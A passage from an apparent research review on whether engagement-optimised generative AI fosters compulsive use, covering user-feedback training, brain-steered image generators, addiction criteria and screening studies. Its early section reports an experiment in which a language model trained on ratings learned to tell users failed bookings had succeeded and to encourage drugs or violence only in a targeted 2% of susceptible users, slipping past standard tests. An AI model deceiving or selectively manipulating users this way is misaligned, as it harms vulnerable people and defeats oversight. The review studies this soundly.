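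This is real-world evidence for part of Pressure. A modest change in what training rewarded coincided with a visible change in the model's behaviour, and the usual measures of user satisfaction did not reveal the problem. It is not evidence of compulsive use, because flattery may earn a thumbs-up without making anyone stay longer. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up ratings.

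### Different treatment for susceptible users

An experiment can isolate the effect of user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on ratings from simulated users, which were programs that played people with set traits. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of the simulated situations. In each round, the researchers generated conversations, collected ratings and trained the model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up.

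Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users it had booked their ticket, because users who heard about the error rated it poorly. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent. At first, every simulated user in these conversations rewarded such encouragement, which is unrealistic, so the researchers made most users reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement.

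Even when the minority was just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by the user description that came with each conversation. Other differences between the groups also worked, so the description did not have to call the person gullible.

Averages would hardly reveal this. Suppose susceptible users give a thumbs-up to 30% of replies before training and 90% afterwards, while other users' rates stay the same. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate rises by only 1.2 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement in the product. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the change, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

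The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the mix. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some situations. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking.

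The main limitation is that the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many exist or how real people would respond. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and the reward was approval rather than time spent. Training larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, gave similar results, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

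Training on minutes of use could create a stronger incentive to cater to susceptible users than training on ratings does. A susceptible user's thumbs-up counts as much as anyone else's, but a user who goes from one hour a day to six adds 300 minutes, as much as 300 people who each stay one minute longer. If a small group can be drawn into very heavy use, a system trained on total minutes can increase that total substantially by treating the group differently. Slot machines earn a large share of their revenue from problem gamblers. Capping the minutes counted per user would weaken this incentive, as would charging a flat subscription.

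The experiment also shows that the danger of per-user generation doesn't depend on training a separate model for each user. One shared model treated two people in opposite ways because it could adapt to what it read about each of them. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if companies do train separate models.

### Intended, tolerated and unnoticed optimisation

None of these cases shows a company trying to make people use a product against their own wishes. But compulsive-use optimisation, meaning training or tuning that raises engagement by raising compulsive use, can also happen when a company only tolerates it or does not notice it.

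Compulsive use is intended if the people who set the target want it, or know that the engagement they are after consists largely of it. Chai Research intended to increase engagement, but its researchers wrote about users who enjoy a conversation and come back for more. The slot-machine designer who wanted customers "totally absorbed" came closer to intending compulsive use, since absorption was itself the goal.

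Optimisation counts as tolerated if someone in the company sees signs of harm and the company carries on because the figures are good. OpenAI fit this pattern for a few days when it launched a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, although those doubts were vague and concerned the model's manner, not compulsive use. It would be a much clearer example if the company had kept the update after recognising the problem.

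Harmful optimisation goes unnoticed when nobody looks for the harm or when the available tests cannot detect it. The model that targeted 2% of its users is the clearest example, because its average ratings and its scores on standard tests would both have reassured a developer. Chai's experiment could have had the same problem, because it counted any user who returned on day 30 as a success, even one who had tried to delete the app the night before.

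The evidence also depends on whether the company intended the optimisation, tolerated it or didn't notice it. The company's targets and design documents may show intent, and warnings that staff raised before a launch may show tolerance. If nobody noticed, there may be no documents, and an investigator would have to study the users or test the system directly.

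## Experiments that steer a generator by brain response or preference

Conversation length and thumbs-up ratings depend on many things besides the strength of a stimulus. In a laboratory, researchers can instead record the activity of a neuron or brain region and use it to choose which image a generator makes next. These experiments are the most direct evidence that a generator can produce a stimulus stronger than a natural one. But most of them measured activity in visual areas of the brain, which may have little to do with compulsive use.

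### Breeding images for one neuron

A closed loop uses the response to one stimulus to make the next. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, built one around neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to faces, bodies or places. Their generator was a neural network, trained on more than a million photographs, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The loop works like selective breeding:

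1. The generator makes 40 images, which at the start are random grey textures.
2. The monkey sees each image for a tenth of a second, and an electrode records how strongly the neuron fires. The firing rate is the image's score.
3. The ten lists of numbers with the highest scores survive unchanged. A genetic algorithm makes 30 new lists by mixing the numbers of successful parents and altering some at random.
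4. The generator turns the lists into the next 40 images, and the cycle repeats for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

The algorithm needs no theory of what the neuron responds to, because it works by trial and error.

Neurons' firing in response to the generated images rose in 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys. The researchers also showed a fixed set of natural images and line drawings throughout, and the response to these stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not just become more active overall. One neuron at first responded more to the fixed set than to the generated images. By the end, the generator was making a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots. When the researchers later tested this neuron on 2,550 natural images, five of the ten that made it fire most showed a monkey's head and torso, so the brown shape may be a crude caricature of a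 monkey.

Ponce and colleagues then compared each neuron's strongest response to a generated image with its strongest response to a natural one. They found a clear difference in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the generated image produced the stronger response in 24 of these. At one site where natural images did slightly better, the most effective image was a photograph of a person who looked after the monkeys, wearing a protective mask and gown. The paper also gives an example in which a generated image produced about 1.4 times the response to the best photograph, but this was in a unit of an artificial neural network, not in a monkey.

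The natural images were also few. An experiment of 250 generations tries about 7,500 different images, while the natural sets held 108 or 2,550. If neurons' responses to photographs follow a bell curve, the strongest response to 2,550 photographs would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and the strongest to a million about 4.9. A catalogue as large as a feed's might therefore have contained a photograph that activated the neuron as strongly as the generated image did. Ponce and colleagues could check this only in the artificial network, which can process any number of pictures. Most of the generated images activated their target unit in the network more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs did. This supports Reach in principle, though only for artificial neurons.

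The method also worked when the score was a coarser signal, the average response of up to 32 recording sites. Firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the sites in three monkeys, respectively. A generator can therefore be steered toward images that activate many neurons at once.

### Realistic images

The images from 2019 were mostly strange blobs, which few people would want in an app. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested whether the loop also works with realistic pictures. In two monkeys, they ran the earlier generator, whose output looks like texture, alongside one called BigGAN, which makes nearly photographic pictures of objects. They counted a run as successful if the neuron came to fire clearly more than it had for the run's first images:

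| Brain area, from early to late processing | Successful runs, texture generator | Successful runs, object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the latest of the three visual areas, the realistic generator and the other one ended at similar firing rates. When both succeeded, the realistic one achieved most of its gain in about 18 generations, compared with 22 for the other. But Wang and Ponce measured success against each run's own starting images, so the table does not show how often the final image would have produced a stronger response than a photograph.

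They also took the final image from runs with the object generator, changed it step by step in many directions, and recorded the firing. After runs that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the neuron gave a bell-shaped curve, usually with its peak near the final image, and 12% gave a steady slope. After weaker runs, only 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% gave a slope. A response that seems to keep rising may therefore have a peak that the experiment has not reached. This fits the pattern of peak shift.

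### Images fitted to one person's brain

Researchers can steer a generator with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a stimulus, instead of measuring a person's response to every image. They rarely have a medical reason to put electrodes into a person's brain, and brain scanners are too slow for a loop of thousands of images. The encoding model predicts the response to each generated image, and researchers show people only the images with the highest predicted response.

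*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) used scans of eight people who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs. The researchers trained an encoding model for each person and averaged the eight models into a group model. They targeted three brain areas, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and written words respectively. For each area, they used the group model to select the 40 photographs, out of 72,000, with the strongest predicted response and to generate 40 new images meant to produce a strong response. Six new volunteers viewed both sets in a scanner, along with images predicted to produce only an average response.

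The selected photographs and the generated images both produced more activity than the average ones, so the model's predictions carried over to new people. But the generated images did not produce more activity than the best photographs in any of the three target areas. They produced about as much for faces and bodies and less for words, possibly because the generator could not produce legible text. In neighbouring areas, the generated images produced more activity than the photographs in two comparisons and less in two others.

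This is a fairer test of Reach than the monkey experiments, because a model selected the photographs from a large catalogue, much as a feed would. Gu and colleagues found no general advantage for generated images. But they used a version of BigGAN that is now badly out of date, and they set it to favour realism over variety.

For a second session, they fitted a model to each volunteer, using that person's responses from the first session. With these models they generated personal images for one face area, the first fusiform face area. Each volunteer saw their own images, images fitted to the group and images fitted to the other volunteers. In this table, a positive number means that the volunteer's own images produced more activity, on a normalised scale, and an asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests:

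| Face area, from early to late processing | Own images compared with the group's | Own images compared with other volunteers' |
|---|---|---|
| Occipital | −0.016 | 0.019 |
| First fusiform (the target) | −0.002 | 0.074 |
| Second fusiform | 0.076 | 0.112* |
| Medial temporal | 0.214* | 0.179* |
| Anterior temporal | 0.122 | 0.134* |

Personal images had no clear advantage in the area they were meant to activate. They did better in later areas, but only the medial temporal area responded significantly more to them than to the group's images. With six volunteers and many comparisons, another study would have to repeat this result before anyone could rely on it.

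Choosing photographs for the individual did not help in any face area, and in the anterior temporal area those photographs did worse than ones chosen for the group. If this pattern is real, it favours generation over selection, because fitting to one person helped only when the system could make images. The personal models were trained on about 2% as much data as the original ones, so better models might produce larger effects.

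Other results suggest that much of the effect is shared across people. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used the average predictions for four people to generate images for five visual areas, then showed the images to four other people. The images produced about as much activity as images had in an earlier test, and in three of the areas they activated the target area significantly more than images made for other areas did. The study did not compare them with photographs, so it shows that generated images can target a brain area but not that they are supernormal.

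### Predicted responses and measured ones

The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain, contributes to emotion and motivation, so it is more closely linked to compulsion than vision is. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, generated images to target the amygdala, but only part of their study measured people's brain activity.

One study used brain scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer* to train encoding models that predict each person's amygdala activity from the images on screen. The predictions were better than chance, but their average correlation with the measured activity was only 0.046, which accounts for about 0.2% of the variation. The average correlation for early visual areas was 0.217. Some of the remaining variation in amygdala activity is noise in the scans, and some may reflect the film's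 sound and story, which the models did not include as inputs.

Jang and Kragel then generated images to maximise the predicted response of the whole amygdala and of its parts. The models of three of the four parts responded more to the images made for them than to images made for other regions. No person saw these images, so the study shows that a generator can activate a weak model of the amygdala but doesn't show how a real amygdala would respond.

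A strong amygdala response would also be hard to interpret. When Jang and Kragel gave the models ordinary photographs that people had rated for pleasantness, the models predicted stronger responses to very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures than to neutral ones. A generator that maximised this response might therefore produce something people want to avoid.

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used people's EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded through the scalp, to guide which images they saw next. But most of its results come from simulations, in which a neural network trained on ten people's recordings predicted the EEG each image would evoke. The system then searched for images whose predicted EEG matched a target. The average similarity score rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 for the best optimised ones.

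Ten volunteers then took part in two live tests. In one, they memorised a picture, and the system used their real EEG to steer new images towards it. Their ratings of how closely the images resembled the picture rose over ten rounds. When Li and colleagues checked whether these ratings agreed with the EEG scores, they excluded four of the ten volunteers because of poor recordings, but did not report a numerical threshold for exclusion.

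In the other test, the system tried to make the volunteers feel happier, using their own ratings instead of EEG to steer the images. Their average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). This is a small and early result, but it's closer to what a product could do, because an app can ask for ratings without recording anyone's brain activity. Neither test looked for an image with a stronger effect than natural ones, and a rise in happiness over ten rounds doesn't show that the images could make someone unable to stop.

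### Pictures, faces and stories that people prefer

Preference studies ask people which of two things they like more, instead of recording their brain activity. *Beautification of images by generative adversarial networks* (Music, Maerten and Wagemans, 2023) combined BigGAN with a network that predicts how beautiful people will find a picture. The system used that network's scores to learn how to change BigGAN's input to make any picture more or less beautiful, by an adjustable amount. In an online test, 542 people chose between a neutral picture and an altered version of it.

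At the highest setting, participants chose the beautified version 81% of the time. At the lowest, which was meant to make the picture uglier, they chose the neutral version 93% of the time, so it seems easier to spoil a picture than to improve it. The generator made both pictures in each pair, so the experiment does not show that people prefer beautified pictures to photographs.

At the highest settings, the gains levelled off and some pictures became less attractive. Music and colleagues consider this a problem for the theory of art that more exaggeration always produces a stronger response. The pattern does fit the peak shift that Hanson found in pigeons. The beautified pictures were also brighter, sharper, more saturated and higher in contrast. Those features and three others accounted for about half of the variation in people's choices, and any photo editor can adjust most of them without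 a generator.

In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 people real and generated faces, in greyscale and cropped to an oval. The generated faces got an average attractiveness rating of 4.58 out of 7, against 3.55 for the real ones, a large difference. The researchers had matched the faces for age, colouring and structure, but the real ones came from a research database of ordinary people, so a comparison with film stars might have turned out differently.

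The same participants then saw pairs of faces and had to pick the one they had seen before. Overall, they did better with generated faces, by 73% to 67%, but this seems to be because they were drawn to generated faces whether or not they had seen them. In mixed pairs, they picked the generated face about 61% of the time, although it was the right answer in only half. Sulimani and colleagues conclude that people may recognise generated faces better, but participants were right 65.5% of the time when both faces were generated, compared with 74.8% when both were real. This agrees with earlier research cited in the paper, which found generated faces more attractive than real ones but less memorable.

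In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that generated content has wide appeal because training leads language models to produce kitsch, meaning competent, conventional work that appeals to emotions nearly everyone shares. A model first learns to predict likely words, which favours familiar phrasing and themes. Developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly.

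In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a new story from the premise of each of ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition. The 101 readers preferred the generated story in 67% of their choices. Readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content called the generated story kitschier 85% of the time. Many readers enjoyed a story more when they considered it kitschier, though those who defined kitsch as bad art did not.

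The generated stories did well against good human work. But a jury had chosen the winning human stories, and juries may value originality more than most readers do, so popular human fiction might have been harder to beat. The explanation also gives little support to the idea that the danger comes from personalisation. Training on many people's ratings moves a model towards what most of them like, which is also what publishers look for in a bestseller.

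### What a link to reward would look like

Even if an image makes a neuron in a person's visual cortex fire twice as fast as any photograph does, the person may not want to see the image again. The visual cortex processes both pleasant and unpleasant sights, so a strong response there could come from an attractive face or from a wound.

The experiments also gave viewers little chance to show that they wanted to see more. The monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second, Gu's volunteers saw each one for two seconds, and the researchers decided what came next. Preference studies let people choose, but choosing the prettier of two pictures takes no effort, and a beauty rating probably measures something closer to "liking" than to "wanting".

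Neuroforecasting, which uses brain activity in a small group to forecast the choices of a much larger one, comes closer to measuring "wanting". It focuses on the nucleus accumbens, the reward area where extra dopamine increased "wanting" in rats. For *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they decided whether to fund documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each person considered 36 real projects and had $5 at stake, because one randomly chosen decision would count.

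Activity in the accumbens and in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps weigh different considerations, predicted whether a volunteer would fund a project. Accumbens activity also forecast which projects would reach their funding goal online weeks later, but medial prefrontal activity and the volunteers' own choices and ratings did not. A second group of 32 people, who saw different projects, showed the same pattern.

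In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) extended this to videos. They compared the brain activity of laboratory volunteers with the choices of two groups online: 2,956 people who made choices about crowdfunding projects and 992 who chose which videos to watch. Activity in the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex together accounted for 25% of the variation in the projects' popularity and 22% in the videos', though only the accumbens contributed significantly. The volunteers' own choices accounted for 10% of the variation for projects and less than 1% for videos.

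Genevsky and colleagues explain this by dividing the value of an option into a part that people share and a part that differs from person to person:

value to one person = shared part + individual part

Suppose a video's value to each viewer is a shared part of 3 plus an individual part, which is +2, +1, −1 and −2 for four viewers. The average value across all four is 3, but a study that tested only the first two would put it at 4.5. A measure that responded only to the shared part would give 3 whichever viewers took part. Genevsky and colleagues think accumbens activity reflects the shared part more than final choices do. In support, they found that this activity forecast choices even among internet users who differed from the volunteers in age, sex and other characteristics.

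If they are right, a generator steered by accumbens activity would mostly find content that attracts many people, and tailoring it to each person might add less than the "digital heroin" argument assumes. Individual differences could still matter, because the volunteers' accumbens responses to the same item agreed only moderately. These studies also predicted only a single decision to fund a project or watch a video, not whether someone would still be watching hours later. Their results are correlational, so raising accumbens activity with a generated video might not make anyone more likely to choose it.

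None of the studies described here generated stimuli to activate the nucleus accumbens, or another central part of the reward system, and then measured the response in people. Jang and Kragel came closest, but they worked on the amygdala and tested their images only on models.

An experiment to fill this gap could start with an encoding model of the accumbens. Even this step would probably be difficult, because the accumbens is small and deep in the brain, like the amygdala, for which predictions were weak. Researchers could use the model to generate some clips and to select others from a large catalogue, then show both sets to new viewers in a scanner. Afterwards, the viewers could press a button repeatedly to see more of either kind. If the generated clips produced more accumbens activity and viewers also pressed more to see them, that would be evidence that the clips were unusually motivating.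 If activity rose but pressing did not, the generated clips would have raised a brain signal without making viewers want more of them.

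## Compulsive use and how it is measured in people

Someone who repeatedly presses a button for more clips clearly wants them, but people also work hard for things they are glad to have. Use counts as compulsive only if it also meets three conditions, which minutes of use don't measure: it goes against the user's considered wishes, their control over it is impaired, and it causes some harm or loss. A considered wish is what someone wants on calm reflection, away from the app. Control is impaired when honest attempts to cut down keep failing. The harm or loss may be to sleep, work, money, health or other people.

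### Four boundaries

A housebound man who talks to a chatbot character for six hours a day and is glad of the company is a heavy user, but not a compulsive one. The case is harder if his old friends have stopped calling because he no longer answers, and he doesn't mind. He has lost touch with them, but he is doing what he wants, so his use isn't compulsive by this definition. But six hours a day may have shaped what he wants, so it would be better to ask him whether he wants to use the app this much after a few weeks away from it than in the middle of a conversation.

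A woman who opens a video app without thinking whenever she waits for a lift, and closes it once she notices, has a habit. Her case is harder to classify if she wishes she didn't do it, because the habit is then unwanted and takes some of her attention. If she stops once the icon is moved to another screen, her control was never badly impaired, but if she goes looking for the icon, habit alone doesn't explain her use.

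People can also regret something they enjoyed. Suppose a man stays up until two every Friday writing a fantasy story with a chatbot. If he looks forward to it on Thursday, he has chosen to accept the tiredness. If he sets an alarm for midnight and ignores it week after week, his control looks impaired. But he might ignore the alarm and still be glad on Saturday that he did. His wishes before and after then conflict, and no measurement can settle which reflects his considered judgment. Economists usually go by the plan made beforehand.

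A programmer who panics when a chatbot goes offline before a deadline depends on it for practical reasons, as an accountant depends on a spreadsheet. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, note that no clinically recognised addiction consists of practical dependence alone. A student who wants to write his essays unaided but gives in every time he tries is harder to classify. He seems to fit the definition of compulsive use, because he fails to cut down and is losing a skill. But if he doesn't open the chatbot for weeks over the summer holiday, when he has nothing to write, that would suggest his difficulty is with essays rather than with the chatbot.

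### Criteria for gambling and gaming

Psychiatrists already have criteria for two kinds of compulsive behaviour that involve no drug. The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines gambling disorder as persistent problematic gambling that causes significant impairment or distress. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder*, a person must also show at least four of nine signs within 12 months:

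- needing to bet more money to get the same excitement
- restlessness or irritability when cutting down
- repeated failed attempts to control, reduce or stop gambling
- frequent preoccupation with gambling
- gambling when distressed
- returning another day to win back losses
- lying about the extent of the gambling
- putting a relationship, job or opportunity at risk
- relying on other people for money after gambling losses

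The threshold is partly a convention. The previous edition required five signs and classed the condition as an impulse-control problem (Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Gambling Disorder Comparison*, 2016). Someone with exactly four signs could therefore receive the diagnosis under the new edition but not the old one.

DSM-5 also lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, which it includes as a condition that needs more research. Shen and colleagues list the criteria as preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance (a need for more and more), loss of control, loss of other interests, continued use despite known problems, deception, escapism and functional loss. A diagnosis requires five of these within 12 months.

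The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, has no such checklist. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines gaming disorder by impaired control over gaming, giving it growing priority over other activities, and continuing or escalating play despite negative consequences. The pattern must significantly impair the person's life and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. This is close to the definition of compulsive use above, except that wanting to stop is not one of the ICD-11 criteria.

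The difference between the manuals matters because most questionnaires count symptoms. A player who thinks about a game all day, misses it when away, wants more of it, uses it to escape worries and hides it from his parents has five of the nine DSM-5 symptoms. He might still be able to stop when he decides to, and might have lost nothing by playing.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Neither manual has a diagnosis specifically for generative AI. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, warn against creating one too soon. They note that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, and that researchers had already produced at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use. They argue that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological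 distress and functional impairment, which existing research did not provide. Using the label anyway could cause ordinary behaviour to be treated as an illness and lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

Shen and colleagues reply that failing to diagnose real problems also harms people, and they cite chatbot users' own accounts as evidence of impairment. Sun and colleagues take a middle position. They use the term "problematic use" because it does not presume an illness, but they conclude that such use has features of addiction.

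Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues set a reasonable standard of evidence. But few good studies existed in early 2025, so the lack of evidence they describe doesn't show that harm is rare. The accounts that Shen and colleagues collected make it hard to deny that some people are affected, though they cannot show how many or whether the chatbot caused their problems.

### Building a scale for problematic AI use

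Sun and colleagues criticise earlier scales for small samples and for assuming that using generative AI leads to addiction. To build their own scale, they took the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder and wrote 40 questions, drawing on existing scales, 12 interviews and two focus groups. They gave the questions to 1,508 adults in China and the United States and found that 31 of the questions fitted the nine criteria well. For a short version, they kept the question that best represented each criterion, then tested these nine questions on a new sample of 1,426 people.

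The questions cover the past year. The one about having "tried to reduce your use of GenAI, but failed" directly addresses impaired control. Others are more ambiguous. A programmer near a deadline could truthfully report feeling insecure without access to AI, and a student may hide using it for fear of being accused of cheating.

People's answers fell into four groups. Sun and colleagues call the highest-scoring group, which made up 5–10% of the samples, "high risk". But the statistical method grouped people by how similar their answers were, and did not identify the score at which harm begins. The question about serious problems at school or work had the lowest scores overall. The researchers compared the scores with other questionnaires, not with clinicians' diagnoses.

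Scores correlated only weakly with how often people used AI each day (0.12), so frequency of use accounted for about 1.4% of the variance in scores. They correlated more strongly with symptoms of attention deficit (0.52) and with rumination, the tendency to dwell on one's feelings (0.40). The scale may therefore be measuring distress that people would have without AI. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems.

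They conclude that problematic AI use resembles the kind of gaming disorder in which people play to escape distress. This conclusion is plausible, but the resemblance is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because they adapted their questions from the criteria for gaming disorder. Comparing countries is also risky because four of the nine questions worked differently in China and the United States, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both.

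### What users themselves describe

The Reddit entries that Shen and colleagues analysed show what people write without a questionnaire in front of them. Of the 334 entries, which came from 14 forums, 197 mentioned symptoms:

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot dominates thoughts and behaviour | 109 | 55% |
| Use conflicts with other parts of life | 63 | 32% |
| Attempts to cut down fail | 45 | 23% |
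| Distress when unable to use it | 38 | 19% |

One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again, felt physical pain when doing anything else, and could relieve the stress only by chatting. This is a good example of compulsive use because it includes impaired control, loss and an apparent wish to stop.

The researchers sorted many of the entries into three types. In 125, people were absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In 86, they had become attached to a chatbot as a companion, and in 13 they could not stop asking it questions. The remedies that helped seemed to differ by type. Among people absorbed in fiction, a hobby or a similar activity, such as writing stories, helped in 18 of 19 reports. Across all types, simply trying to stop was helpful in 13 reports and unhelpful in 15.

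Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. Some users instead opened more chats at once or turned to chatbots for more kinds of task. This alone does not show tolerance, because people also use a tool for more things as they learn what it can do.

These percentages describe people who chose to write about addiction on Reddit, whom the researchers found by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". The percentages therefore don't measure how common the problem is among users in general. The sample leaves out people who recovered without posting and people who never saw their use as a problem.

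### Why a good screen can mostly be wrong

Suppose 1% of an app's users are compulsive, and a questionnaire has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It then flags 80% of compulsive users and correctly clears 95% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive users | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other users | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
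| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

If 100 of 10,000 users are compulsive, a questionnaire that flags 80% of compulsive users and 5% of other users will flag 575 people, of whom only 80, or about 14%, are compulsive. The questionnaire is reasonably accurate, but most of the people it flags are not compulsive users because other users are so much more numerous. If 10% of users were compulsive, about 64% of the people flagged by the same questionnaire would be compulsive users.

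False alarms also distort estimates of how common the problem is. If p is the true share of compulsive users, the share that the questionnaire flags is:

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p

A measure with this accuracy would flag 5% of users even if nobody were compulsive. If it flagged 10%, the true share of compulsive users would be about 6.7%. The real accuracy of Sun and colleagues' grouping is unknown, but if it were the same, their range of 5–10% would correspond to a true share between zero and about 6.7%.

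The same problem makes products harder to compare. If 2% of one app's users were compulsive and 1% of another's, the questionnaire would flag 6.5% of users on the first app and 5.75% on the second. A study that compared only the flagged percentages could easily miss that compulsive use was twice as common on the first app.

Having clinicians interview everyone the questionnaire flagged would remove most of the false positives. If the interviews were as accurate as the questionnaire and their errors were independent of its errors, clinicians would confirm 64 of the 80 compulsive users and wrongly confirm about 25 of the 495 other people flagged. About 72% of the confirmed cases would be real, but the two steps together would miss 36 of the original 100 compulsive users.

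### Giving people a way to stop

Questionnaires depend on people's descriptions of their own self-control. Researchers can instead offer people a way to limit their own use and observe whether they take it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) did this in *Digital Addiction*, a study of about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They define addiction as habit formation, in which using something now increases later demand for it, combined with self-control problems, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

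In one experiment, participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for each app on their phone. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted, and most could not override a limit immediately. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The average participant would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which people who simply enjoy an app would have little reason to do.

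Participants may have set limits partly to please the researchers, whose surveys guided them to choose limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering limits without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. But wanting to please the researchers is unlikely to be the only reason people kept their limits for 12 weeks.

Some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. During that time they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. Most of the reduction disappeared after the payments ended, but they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This remaining reduction suggests habit formation, though some participants may just have discovered other things to do.

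From these results and an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because excess use today feeds the habit that increases use later. In a simplified version of this reasoning, suppose each extra minute eventually leads to another 0.54 minutes, each of which has the same effect in turn. The total is then:

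22 ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48 minutes

The 31% is an average share of minutes, not the share of people who are addicted. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Someone who exceeds their planned use by ten minutes has a self-control problem in the economists' sense, but that is not compulsive use, which also requires harm or loss.

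The brief also warns that the participants were volunteers, that the study took place during the pandemic, and that short videos have since become much more popular. The study did not cover AI chatbots, but the brief's distinction between addictive and merely engaging features would apply to them. Both kinds of feature increase minutes of use, but an addictive one should make people want to restrict their future use, while a merely engaging one should make them want to allow themselves more.

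However, limits can miss people who don't recognise their problem, because those people have no reason to ask for them. Even after a reminder of their recent use, participants who received neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 4%. This average error is small, but the people with the least insight may be among those most at risk.

### Paying people to leave

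A stronger test removes the product. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe two large experiments before the 2020 US election, one on Facebook and one on Instagram. In each, some people left the platform for six weeks, while a comparison group left for only the first week. The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about two places.

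These averages suggest that the platforms slightly harm mood, but they are weak evidence about compulsive use. The average gain from leaving could be small even if a few people gained a lot, and someone whose mood improves after leaving may have been able to leave all along.

The amount of money people demand to give up an app is ambiguous too, because a user who loves the app might name a high price, but so might one who can't face being without it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers told the students that an amount would be drawn at random and offered only if it met the student's stated price. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because naming too high a price could make them miss an offer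 they would have accepted. On average, users wanted $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

### Wishing a product away

Bursztyn and colleagues then asked students how they would value having all participants at their university, themselves included, leave the platform for four weeks. Instead of asking for payment, users would now pay an average of $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram.

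Some students keep using a platform they wish did not exist, and the researchers attribute this to other people's use of it rather than to addiction. When these students gave their main reason for staying, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram named the fear of missing out, and fewer named addiction. A student who leaves Instagram alone loses touch with what is going on, but would miss much less if everyone left together. These students may therefore feel trapped because others use the platform, even if they have full control over their own use.

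How many users wish an app did not exist also depends on how researchers ask. In the payment experiment, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, but only 33% of users said in the survey that they would prefer a world without it. Some users may like the idea of four weeks without TikTok but not want it gone for good.

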